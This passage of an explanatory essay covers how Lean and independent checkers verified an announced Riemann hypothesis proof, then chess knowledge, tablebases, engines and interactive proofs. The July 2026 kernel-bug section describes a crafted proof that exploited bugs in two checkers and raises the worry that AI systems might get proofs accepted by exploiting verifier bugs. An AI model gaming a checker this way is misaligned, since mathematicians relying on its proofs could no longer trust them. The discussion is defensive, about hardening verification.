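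For the Riemann hypothesis, there was very little to compare. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts nineteen lines of statement, or twenty-four with the list of axioms, and explains what each condition is for. The most important line was already in Mathlib, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof. In ordinary language, it states that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then s has real part ½. Without the condition about even numbers, the statement would be false, because the function is zero at −2.

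The condition that s is not 1 was missing when David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. Mathematicians leave the zeta function undefined at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Lean sets 1/0 equal to 0. As a result, Mathlib's zeta function has a value of about −0.977 at 1, which has no mathematical significance. If that value had happened to be 0, the formal hypothesis without the condition would have been false for a reason that had nothing to do with prime numbers. Since it isn't 0, the condition makes no difference. Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who constructed the function, describe this part of the library in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).

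The lines about the generalized hypothesis came with Alpöge's release, so fewer people had examined them beforehand. Some of the functions they cover have zeros with real part 0, and the statements exclude these by requiring a real part greater than 0. Artificial Wasteland proved in Lean that weakening this to "at least 0" would make the statements false.

A twenty-line statement still depends on the definitions underneath it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. The kernel checks the theorems, so readers needn't take them on trust, but they do rely on the definitions that the statement uses. They can test a definition by what has been proved about it, without working through its code. For example, Mathlib contains proofs that its zeta function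 equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … whenever s has real part greater than 1, and that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so Mathlib's must be the right one, even if its definition looks strange.

Definitions can be much harder to check, as with the classification of finite simple groups. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of this theorem. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library. Around 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of all 26 exceptional groups outside the regular families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence by far that they were correct was that Axiom's code proves the theorem.

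This is reasonable up to a point, though it sounds circular. The theorem states that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If someone had mistyped the definition of one exceptional group, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. An accepted proof is therefore good evidence that nothing is missing, but it gives no evidence about whether the list includes too much. If one entry amounted to "any simple group with more than a million elements", the theorem would be true but far less interesting, and the kernel would still accept a proof of it.

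A formal proof may also fail to match the written one. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written proof. The theorem can be correct even if the written proof contains a mistake.

Alpöge's proof at first had no written version that could differ from the code, but people soon began writing them. Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions and proves none of them outright. *De 17 millions de lignes de code à 43 pages* (Lausson, 2026) describes a much shorter account that a Google employee produced with the company's Gemini model, and which no mathematician had reviewed as of 30 November. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that omits the proof of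 one arithmetical bound. The Lean check makes it very likely that authors can fill such gaps, but it doesn't certify any particular way of filling them.

### Does the code compile, and what does it prove?

Compiling means running Lean on all the files to see whether it accepts them, which can be hard when the files are very large. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean that Claude had written to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, because Lean files are programs and could in theory delete everything on the machine.

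Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and all obtained the same raw proof file, which would be extremely unlikely if a random hardware fault had corrupted one of the runs. One of the first to compile it was Simon DeDeo, who had earlier helped to model how confidence spreads through a proof.

But a proof that compiles can still have gaps that its author left on purpose. Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" for proofs to be supplied later, and authors can also add their own axioms. Someone who declared the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, for example, could then prove it trivially. Rubinstein therefore had Lean list every axiom that the theorems depend on and found only the three standard ones, which most Lean proofs use. One of them is a form of the axiom of choice, which mathematicians use routinely.

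Buzzard's third question is whether the code uses a subtler trick, changing what a name or symbol means somewhere in its 175,187 files so that a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" is really about something else. Nobody could rule this out by reading the files, so the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote a separate small file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs then compared this statement with the theorem the library proves and found that they were the same.

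Sernau's shorter proof passed the same comparison, though it uses a later version of Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compared the two versions and found that the top-level definitions agreed but some lower-level ones had changed. It seems very unlikely that the update changed the meaning of the Riemann hypothesis, but Sutherland wrote that he had not formally checked that the two versions are equivalent.

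### How a kernel checks a proof

In Lean, every object has a type, such as "natural number" or "function from natural numbers to natural numbers". Statements are types too, and a proof of a statement is an object of that type. To check a proof, Lean's kernel computes the proof's type and compares it with the statement the author claims to have proved.

For example, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If h is such a function and a is a proof of A, then h(a) is a proof of B. The kernel looks up what type of input h needs, works out the type of a, checks that they match, and accepts h(a) as a proof of B. If a were a proof of a different statement C, the types would not match and the kernel would reject h(a). To check a long proof, the kernel repeats this for nested expressions many millions of times.

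The kernel also has to recognise different ways of writing the same thing. If a theorem needs a fact about 4 and the author has proved it for 2 + 2, the kernel can calculate that these are equal. This makes a kernel more complicated than the example suggests, because it may have to unfold long chains of definitions to determine whether two expressions match.

The check doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. Arkoudas and Bringsjord recommended this arrangement after the four-colour theorem.

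### The bug of July 2026

In July 2026, Lean's kernel turned out to have a bug that could let a malicious program "prove" any statement. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), the kernel skipped a check on one unusual kind of definition. A program could use this to get a proof of a contradiction accepted, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

The bug became public through an invalid proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Ramana Kumar, working with AI assistance, published the proof on 25 July, and Lean accepted it. According to the developers' timeline, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction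 three days later, and the developers released a fix within an hour of the report.

Lean's users could already export a proof and run it through a checker that somebody else had written, on the assumption that the other program would not have the same bug. One such checker, nanoda, did not have the bug, but Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that it accepted the false disproof as well. Kumar had written the proof so that it also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda, which its developers had only just fixed.

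Two checkers with different bugs protect very well against accidental errors, as independent readers do for an ordinary proof. They protect much less well against a proof built to get past both, because whoever builds it can study each program and look for its weak point. The same is true when the proof comes from an AI system that has learned to get its proofs accepted by any available means. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to, but he takes the worry seriously, partly because AI models have become very good at finding such bugs.

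The Collatz disproof also had a conclusion so surprising that any expert would have looked for a trick. A fake proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have aroused less suspicion, because most mathematicians already believe the hypothesis.

### A checker with its own proof

Adding more checkers helps somewhat, and Breitner says there are now 36 in a public collection. He thought the real solution was a verified checker, a program proven never to accept a false statement. Mario Carneiro had been working on one for years. His *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker written in Lean itself and a partial proof of its correctness, and the work had already uncovered one soundness bug in Lean. The work was still unfinished in the summer of 2026, so Breitner looked for a quicker way.

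His first attempt was a checker that justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It interpreted every Lean type as a set and every object as a member of one. Whenever it assigned a type to an object, it also had to prove that the member representing the object belonged to the set representing the type. Whenever it simplified an expression, it had to prove that the old and new versions stood for the same thing. This would give good protection against fake proofs, because a contradiction has no proofs. The natural set for it is therefore the empty set, and no checker could show that the empty set has a member.

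This program could handle a large part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it. He then wrote con-leche, which has a proof of soundness for the whole program and so doesn't need to justify each step separately. He had only just finished it when Alpöge released the Riemann proof.

The Lean and Mathlib communities ran the proof through Lean's own kernel, the verified checkers con-leche and con-ron, and several more checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. All of them accepted it. They worked on an exported file containing only data, so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) records that two independent kernels had accepted the full proof before midnight UTC on the day of its release. Nanoda, with its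 old bug fixed, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend. Six kernels later accepted Sernau's short version in a five-hour run.

The soundness proofs for con-leche and con-ron assume the axioms of set theory. They have to assume something, for the reasons Gödel gave, and this assumption is modest for most mathematicians, who use set theory anyway. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and how to translate a version of that type theory back into set theory. Translating back requires some extra axioms about very large infinite sets, but most specialists regard these axioms as safe.

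The proof that the checker, con-leche, is sound is itself a formal proof, so another program has to check it, and that program could have a bug. But for a fake proof of the Riemann hypothesis to get through this way, the bug would have to hide a mistake in con-leche's soundness proof, and the fake proof would have to exploit that same mistake. Someone planning this would have needed to start before con-leche existed. This is much less likely than a single undiscovered bug in a single kernel.

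### What people still have to trust

Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because of these checks does not need to trust Claude, Alpöge or any of the 17 million lines, but they still rely on several other things.

- **The statement.** The twenty-odd lines and the definitions beneath them must mean what mathematicians mean. For the zeta function this is about as secure as anything of the kind can be, since experts examined the wording before there was a proof. For the classification of finite simple groups, it is probably the weakest point.
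- **The axioms.** If set theory contained a contradiction, con-leche's proof of soundness would be worthless. So would a great deal of the mathematics that people have checked by hand.
- **The software and hardware.** A proof of soundness is about a program as someone wrote it, and not about the compiler that translated it or the chip that ran it. Here the protection comes from repeating the check on different machines with different programs.
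- **The people who ran the checks.** Very few mathematicians have compiled the proof themselves. Rubinstein has published the scripts he used, along with a dated log that includes the problems he met, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat his work.

None of these is a reason for serious doubt about the Riemann hypothesis. The last two are empirical, so people have the same mixed kind of knowledge as they had of the four-colour theorem, but with a far smaller program to trust. People who rely on the machine's check also depend on fewer human judgments than readers of a long journal article do, and they can say exactly which ones.

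### Twelve referees and a kernel

Thomas Hales has had a proof checked both by human referees and by machine. In 1998 he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space. Greengrocers stack oranges in one of the densest arrangements. His proof combined some 300 pages of mathematics with extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, and after four years their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the calculations. The journal published the paper in 2005.

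The 99% figure was an impression, not a calculation, and it is hard to say how anyone should use it. The referees had followed the plan of the proof and found it convincing. Their remaining doubt was about thousands of tedious inequalities and cases, which a kernel is good at checking. Hales started a project to write out a formal proof, and his team finished it in 2014. Hales estimates that the proof took about 20 years of human work and is about 500,000 lines long.

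By 2026, writing a formal proof took far less work. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, from Anthropic, records that Claude took about eleven days to write its formal proof of the theorem. People had understood the arguments for the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem for years before a machine checked them, but a machine checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before people understood it. Whether mathematicians can be satisfied with that is a separate question from whether they know the theorem is true.

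Unlike a kernel, referees can also notice when a definition is odd, when a theorem is less interesting than it sounds, or when an argument would prove more than its author realised. But a kernel doesn't get tired or give a famous author the benefit of the doubt, and it checks the last case as thoroughly as the first.

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a different one, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, Vakil had planned to wait another year, and the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading the manuscript for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several readers had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Masullo had not presented the draft as finished. An expert can assess such a report without trusting the model, because it points to a particular page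 where the expert can check whether the argument fails.

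## Do chess players know who is winning?

Lean's kernel checked every step of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. No person or program has done this for the claim that White wins at chess if Black starts without a queen, yet strong players don't doubt it. In 1998, subscribers to Foundations of Mathematics, a mailing list for logicians and philosophers, argued about whether those players know it.

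The mathematician Reuben Hersh defined mathematics as abstract thought whose results are reproducible and on which everyone competent agrees. Joe Shipman, a chess master, objected in *Why Hersh can't distinguish between math and chess* (1998) that the queen claim fits this definition. Chess is abstract, all good players agree about the queen, and whenever two players of similar strength try it, the one with the queen wins. Shipman thought players know the claim, in the sense of having a justified true belief, but he denied that this was mathematical knowledge because there was "nothing even remotely approaching a mathematical proof".

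### Judgements that players treat as axioms

In *Chess "theorems"* (1998), Shipman recalled that refuting a gambit (an opening that gives up material for an attack) in print had felt like writing a proof, except that he could stop analysing once one side was a bishop ahead. He suggested that judgements about which leads are winning work as the "axioms" of chess. The safest was that an extra queen wins. He wrote that any master given a few minutes a move could win with one within 200 moves against all the world's computers and grandmasters together.

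In *chess "axioms" and untraversed gaps* (1998), the philosopher Don Fallis replied that the axioms of chess are its rules. The rules already determine whether White wins, so the claim needs a proof like any other. A mistaken "axiom" would contradict the rules and make every statement provable. "A bishop ahead is enough to win", taken literally, is mistaken in this way, because a king and bishop can't checkmate a lone king. In *chess contest* (1998), Harvey Friedman asked Shipman for an interesting condition under which being a queen ahead is enough to win. Such a condition is hard to state because it must exclude every position where the player who is ahead is about to be mated or can't escape an endless series of checks.

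Fallis still thought it reasonable to rely on the queen claim, since someone could surely construct a proof "given enough time, money, and graduate students", if the universe lasted long enough. He admitted that the evidence for this was inductive, because it came from players' experience. He then asked whether mathematicians do anything different when they leave out steps they expect to work. The evidence is similar in kind, but mathematicians can usually supply a missing step if a referee doubts it, while nobody can supply the missing steps for the queen claim.

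### What a series of games can't prove

Julio Gonzalez Cabillon claimed in *chess "theorems"* (1998) that top professionals can turn their conjectures into theorems by playing the right moves against any defence someone chooses. Friedman (1998) replied, under the same title, that even perfect moves against particular defences don't prove a theorem. "White can force a win" means that White can win against every defence, and each game tests only one defence.

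Friedman also conjectured that no proof of up to 2¹⁰⁰ symbols (about 10³⁰) settles whether the opening position is a draw. The conjecture covers proofs from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, including those that use abbreviations. A longer proof certainly exists, because chess is finite.

Five years later, in *WILD chess conjectures* (2003), Friedman raised the limit to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. That version is false. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most 13⁶⁴ arrangements, or about 2 × 10⁷¹. Whose turn it is, castling rights, en passant captures and the count for the fifty-move rule multiply this by about 30,000. The rule about repeated positions doesn't affect any values, because a player who can force a win can do so without repeating. A proof could list every position with its value and check each value against the values of the positions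 one move later. At a billion symbols per position, this proof would have fewer than 10⁸⁵ symbols, far below the limit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰¹.

The original limit is harder to assess. A proof needn't list all of the 10⁴³ positions Shannon estimated, which would not fit in 10³⁰ symbols. To show that White can at least draw, it must give one White move in each position it reaches and cover every possible Black reply. If each player always has 30 moves, the proof covers 30 of the 900 ways to play the next two moves, so it needs roughly the square root of the total number of lines. If the same holds for positions, a few times 10²¹ would be enough, and even at a million symbols each, the proof would be short enough to make the conjecture false.

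Checkers suggests a larger number. It has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues needed about 10¹⁴ calculations to solve it in 2007, thousands of times the square root of the number of positions. The same exponent gives about 10²⁹ positions for chess, and at a hundred symbols each the proof would exceed Friedman's limit. Both estimates are very rough, so the conjecture could easily be true or false.

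Friedman also asked how much shorter a proof would be for the position without Black's queen. That proof would need a strategy for only one player, whereas proving a draw takes one for each. White could also exchange pieces to reach simpler positions. Even so, nobody seems to be close to a proof. In a 2020 discussion, *Chess solved?*, a programmer called Angrim admitted wasting a fair amount of computer time trying to find one.

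### Riis and the bigger boards

When masters analyse a game, they pick out the critical lines and judge the positions at the end of them. In *Mathematical knowledge vs. Chess knowledge* (1998), the mathematician Søren Riis, also a strong player, suggested that no such judgement would count as a proof, except in very simple positions. He thought chess knowledge could become mathematical only if people replaced each judgement with further analysis, until they had written out most of the tree of possible games.

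To illustrate this, he imagined chess on a board n squares wide, with more rows of pieces as the board gets bigger. He thought any player would find it obvious that these games are draws, because the advantage of moving first fades on a large board. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. For each n, the shortest ZFC proof that the n-by-n game is a draw has some length f(n).
2. As the board grows, so does the tree of games, so f(n) increases without limit.
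3. A single proof that all the games are draws would give a proof for each n, because one could just substitute the number.
4. So ZFC can't prove that all the games are draws.

The trouble is that substituting a number takes space. Writing down n takes about log n symbols, so if a general proof has L symbols, the proof for a particular n has about L + c log n, where c is some constant. This increases without limit as well, even though a general proof exists. For the argument to work, f(n) must therefore grow faster than log n. (Riis counted steps instead of symbols, and on that count the answer depends on how much a single step may contain.)

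If a proof has to include most of the game tree, then f(n) grows much faster than log n and the argument works. But that is the claim Riis was trying to support, and it isn't true of every chess position. Maliković (2018) presents a single machine-checked proof that a king and rook beat a lone king on every square board more than three squares wide. The proof doesn't get longer as the board and its game tree grow. Riis had allowed for simple endings with a uniform strategy, and he mentioned Hex as a game where a general argument avoids the tree. The opening position in chess is far more complicated than a rook ending, but nobody has shown that there is no general argument for it.

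Complexity theory doesn't supply the result Riis needed, which was about one starting position for each board size. In an exchange that Friedman (2004) quotes in *Is Chess ripe for foundational exposition/research?*, Timothy Chow points out that no algorithm can solve every position on n-by-n boards in polynomial time, meaning a time limited by some fixed power of n. But this concerns arbitrary positions, and Friedman thought it had little to do with ordinary chess.

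Riis ended by suggesting that a proof of P = NP would give a fast way to find wins in k moves on huge n × n boards, for any fixed k, and that this method could not be proved to work from any acceptable axioms. The P = NP problem asks whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly, where "quickly" means in polynomial time. But trying every line already takes only polynomial time. A player has at most about 4n³ moves on each turn, so there are at most about (4n³)²ᵏ lines to try, which is polynomial in n when k is fixed.

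Riis called these ideas "wild speculations" and said they could be badly wrong. Even the claim that the larger games are draws is a guess, since nobody has experience playing them.

### Positions with a known value

Researchers can use tablebases to compare players' judgements with the truth in positions with few pieces. A program that builds a tablebase starts by marking every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program must build the tablebases for those positions first. People accept the results on the same partly empirical grounds as the four-colour theorem.

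Complete tablebases stop at seven pieces, counting the kings, which is about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ positions. In February 2026, the chess site Lichess announced in *Op1* that it had put part of the eight-piece tablebase online. Marc Bourzutschky generated this part, which covers positions where a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's way on the same file. These are 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in real games. This part takes up 63 tebibytes, and Lichess doesn't expect a complete eight-piece tablebase soon.

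Some wins take hundreds of moves. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) gives a record of 262 moves to mate with six pieces and 549 with seven. Among eight-piece endings without pawns, Bourzutschky found one that takes 584 moves just to reach mate or a winning ending with fewer pieces. Those moves pass without a capture or pawn move, so the position is a draw under the fifty-move rule. Whether "White wins" is true of a position can therefore depend on which rules the tablebase includes.

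A few games have complete solutions. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) describes a table covering every position of Connect Four, which took 47 hours to compute. The first player wins by starting in the centre. For checkers, Schaeffer's team showed that the opening position is a draw and found a strategy for each side, without working out every other position. *Othello is Solved* (2023) gives the same kind of solution for Othello, which is also a draw.

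Checkers players thought their game was a draw, and the solution in 2007 proved them right. Shipman had already described checkers as "played out" in *Reply to Gonzales Cabillon on whether chess is a draw* (1998). This is encouraging for chess players, most of whom think the opening position in chess is also a draw, but chess has far more positions, and one success is limited evidence.

### Where experts were wrong

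Tablebases have often corrected masters. Lichess gives several examples from its new eight-piece tables and a few nine-piece calculations:

- Tigran Petrosian had a won position against Viktor Korchnoi in 1976, but the game ended in a draw.
- In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match, Garry Kasparov had only one move that would have held the draw against Anatoly Karpov. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this.
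- Peter Leko could have beaten Alexander Beliavsky in 2000 from a type of position that players normally consider drawn.
- Michael Adams had a winning position against Hannes Stefansson in 2023, but only drew.

Composers of chess problems, who have as much time as they like, make mistakes too. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* describes a study that was supposed to end in an elegant stalemate. The tablebase revealed two other moves that win for Black.

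These examples don't tell us how often experts are wrong, because people chose them for being surprising. ChessBase reports that tablebases also confirmed much of Alexey Troitsky and André Chéron's hand analysis of the ending of two knights against a pawn. The experts' mistakes come from positions where the result was close, often because only one move was good enough. Nobody has found a tablebase position in which masters misjudged an advantage as large as an extra queen with everything else equal.

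A player can also know that a position is won without being able to win it. A queen almost always beats a rook when the kings are the only other pieces. But in ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales*, a journalist recalls asking Karpov and Kasparov to win this ending against a home computer in a tournament press room. They failed, and laughed in amazement at the computer's defence.

### How far to trust an engine

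Most players now use an engine, a program that plays chess, to judge who is winning. Engines beat every human, but *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) points out that in most positions they are not guaranteed to be right, whereas a tablebase plays perfectly in the positions it covers.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to measure how often Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network, makes mistakes. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Using only its network, without looking ahead, Leela made mistakes in about 0.23% of 20.6 million four-piece positions. With a small search of 400 simulations before each move, it made 714 mistakes in those positions, or about one in 29,000, and none in three-piece positions.

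In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) included some five-piece endings and found error rates between 1% and 2% for both engines without search. In drawn positions with a king, bishop and knight against a king and pawn, Stockfish's rate was 7.5%. Search again removed most of the mistakes in the endings where they tried it. Engines normally search far more deeply than they did in either study, so these figures overstate the error rate of an engine at full strength.

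A test in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* better reflects normal play. In 50,000 fast games, Stockfish with six-piece tablebases scored 50.2% against Stockfish without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Stockfish evidently loses very few points by not knowing the exact values of simple endings.

None of this measures how accurate engines are in the opening, where there is nothing to compare their evaluations with. Researchers can check whether an engine's evaluations are consistent with each other, though consistent evaluations can still be wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) gives examples where Leela evaluated two equivalent positions differently, so at least one evaluation must have been wrong.

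High ratings don't settle the matter either, because they compare players with each other and don't measure how far the best engine is from perfect play. Under the Elo system, a player rated D points below an opponent should score about 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game. *PAWN* (2026) gives the first version of Stockfish a rating of 2747 and Stockfish 18 a rating of 3692, so the first version should score about 0.4 points in a hundred games against Stockfish 18.

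A chess engine usually evaluates a position as a number, traditionally in hundredths of a pawn. In the *Chess solved?* discussion, Dann Corbit calculated that an advantage of 444 or more almost certainly wins. Another participant, jp, replied that this sounded like a statistical observation and so only a rule of thumb. A report of a forced mate is much stronger evidence. The engine has searched the relevant lines to the end, so the mate exists if the program is correct.

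### Winning without a queen

Shipman's claim that anyone who denied the value of the extra queen would "get checkmated" is no longer always true. Volunteers have built versions of Leela to play people from bad starting positions. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs them, has reported the results in *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* and posts that Restrepo quotes in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*.

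| Leela starts without | Time for each human player | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 3 minutes | Grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest, July 2025 | Leela won 3–1 |
| Queen | Bullet (about a minute) | Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura | Match drawn |
| Queen (opponent lacks a knight) | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Xiong won 20–14 |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
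| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 31 games against players with an average rating of 2166, November 2025 | Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 |

Xiong won a prize for being the first player to finish ahead over thirty consecutive games. Several other grandmasters tried and failed.

None of this changes the game value of the starting position, which assumes perfect play by both sides. If an extra queen forces a win, then in every game that Leela won or drew, the human made at least one move that lost the forced win. Proving that the position isn't lost for Leela would require showing that it has a defense against every possible attack. Neither Leela's wins nor the masters' wins can prove the position's value, because those games cover only some of the possible moves.

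Leela's methods also depend on human mistakes. Kaufman says it keeps the position closed or chaotic until its opponent overlooks something. According to a post in the same forum thread, the bots' developers tune them against a program that imitates a fallible human. The developers are looking for moves that are hard for people to answer, which may not be the best moves against a perfect opponent.

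People do better when they have more time. According to another post in the thread, a player needs a rating of about 2550 to break even against Leela without its queen in games with one minute plus a second a move, but only about 2350 with five minutes. Strong players can win with enough time, according to the same post. We would expect this if the winning moves exist but are hard to find. Kaufman calls the queen-for-knight position "resignable", although his program regularly wins from it.

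Shipman had excluded blitz from his prediction, so these results don't refute it. But they do count against his test, because whether someone who denies a claim gets checkmated depends on how well they play as well as on whether the claim is true. The slow games in Jerusalem also contradicted the belief that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer, which Kaufman writes had seemed obvious for decades. Players had treated two claims as one, that an extra rook is enough to win and that they could win with it against anyone. Only the second has turned out to be false.

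Shipman proposed another test, based on betting. Suppose Kasparov denied that White can at least draw from the normal opening position. Shipman would offer him money to play a ten-game match against a top grandmaster, letting him choose one colour for every game, and Kasparov would surely choose White. That choice would show what Kasparov believes, and that White does better in practice. Perfect play could still favour Black, though that seems unlikely. Shipman was more cautious about whether the opening position is a draw. He guessed that 98% of grandmasters think it is, but called the claim "just a plausible conjecture".

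### Can reliable judgement be knowledge?

Some philosophers would say that players can know a queen wins without being able to prove it. According to reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. People recognise faces this way, and perhaps masters recognise won positions this way too.

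Whether a process is reliable depends on how we describe it. Tablebases have repeatedly shown that masters misjudged difficult endings. Masters seem far more reliable when one side has a huge advantage and there are no immediate threats, at least where anyone can check. The queen claim concerns a position of this second kind, but the claim that the opening is a draw doesn't, because the opening position is balanced and a single unnoticed resource for White could change the result.

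One objection is that a player's experience covers almost none of the game tree. If people and computers had played a trillion games with a hundred positions in each, they would have reached at most 10¹⁴ positions, or one in 10²⁹ of Shannon's estimated total. The sample is also biased, because opponents mostly play natural-looking moves and usually resign when they lose their queen for nothing. Players have therefore learned how strong an extra queen is from opponents who hardly tried to defend without one. A tablebase win that takes 500 moves also shows that perfect play can look nothing like the chess people know.

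This is a serious objection to the claim that the opening is a draw. It is weaker against the queen claim, because Black would need more than one brilliant defensive idea to save the game. Black would need a good enough answer to everything White might try, including exchanging pieces, attacking the king or slowly collecting pawns. If any one of these plans works against every defence, White wins. Players can be wrong about many particular lines and still be right about the result.

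The second reason is that people have now seen much better defence. By December 2025, Leela had played nearly 700,000 games without its queen, mostly against people who were motivated to win. It found many ways to make winning difficult, but Kaufman still considers the position lost. A belief that has held up against so much strong defence is not a lucky guess, though it remains unproven. If the queen claim is true, it seems reasonable to say that good players know it, in the same fallible way that people know most things outside mathematics.

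Even when chess players know who is winning, they have trouble passing that knowledge on. Shipman observed in *More on chess and math* (1998) that players become convinced by introspection and can't produce a proof for others to examine. A beginner has to take a master's word for it or lose enough games to be persuaded. Shipman hoped to bring chess closer to mathematics by widening the notion of proof to include interactive proofs, in which someone with little computing power tests a powerful prover's claim by asking random questions.

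## Can a few random questions establish a claim too long to check?

Software that needs a large prime number usually picks a number at random and tests it with a method that Gary Miller published in 1976 and Michael Rabin developed in 1980. The method asks a few random questions about the number, and it has a small, known chance of giving the wrong answer. To test an odd number n:

1. Halve n − 1 until the result is odd, and call that result d.
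2. Pick a random number a, called a base, from 1 to n − 1.
3. Divide aᵈ by n and keep the remainder. If it is 1 or n − 1, then n passes.
4. Otherwise, square the remainder and reduce it modulo n, and repeat this until just before the power of a reaches n − 1. If n − 1 ever turns up as a remainder, n passes. If it doesn't, n is composite, meaning a product of smaller numbers.

A prime n always passes. By Fermat's little theorem, aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, and only the remainders 1 and n − 1 have a square equal to 1 modulo a prime n. The successive squarings therefore either start at 1 or reach n − 1 just before they reach 1.

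A composite number sometimes passes too. For n = 91, d is 45. With base 2 the remainder is 57, so 91 is composite (it is 7 × 13). With base 10 the remainder is 90, so 91 passes. Eighteen of the ninety possible bases are misleading, meaning that 91 passes with them. Rabin proved that for any odd composite number, at most a quarter of the bases are misleading. The chance that a composite number passes with k random bases is therefore at most 1/4ᵏ. For fifty bases this is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

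That figure is the chance of picking fifty misleading bases. The chance that a number that passes is composite also depends on how likely the number was to be prime beforehand. Easwaran (2009) sets out the calculation in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*. About one in 1,150 odd numbers with 1,000 digits is prime. If someone tests such numbers with ten bases, Rabin's bound allows about one composite to pass for every thousand primes. With fifty bases, it allows about one for every 10²⁷ primes.

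Miller's original version used no randomness. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, every odd composite number n fails the test with some base no larger than 2(ln n)², so an odd number that passes with every base up to that limit is certainly prime. The Lean proof that Rubinstein checked covers the form of the hypothesis that this result requires. For a 1,000-digit number, Miller's version tests about 10.6 million bases instead of fifty. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a fast method that needs neither randomness nor the hypothesis, but programmers still mostly use random bases because they are much quicker.

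### A weak verifier and a powerful prover

Nobody has to help with a primality test. For harder claims, the person asking the questions needs somebody who can answer them.

Suppose Ann can't tell red from green, and Ben says that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. Ann holds one in each hand, puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks Ben whether she did. Ben always answers correctly if the colours differ, but can only guess if they don't. His chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

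This is an interactive proof, with Ann as the verifier and Ben as the prover. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. MIT's *The sum-check protocol* explains that proofs since Euclid had been lists of formulas, each following from axioms and earlier lines, and that long computations probably don't all have short proofs of that kind. An interactive proof must meet two conditions:

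- **Completeness.** If the claim is true, a prover who follows the rules convinces the verifier, always or almost always.
- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier except with some small probability, called the soundness error.
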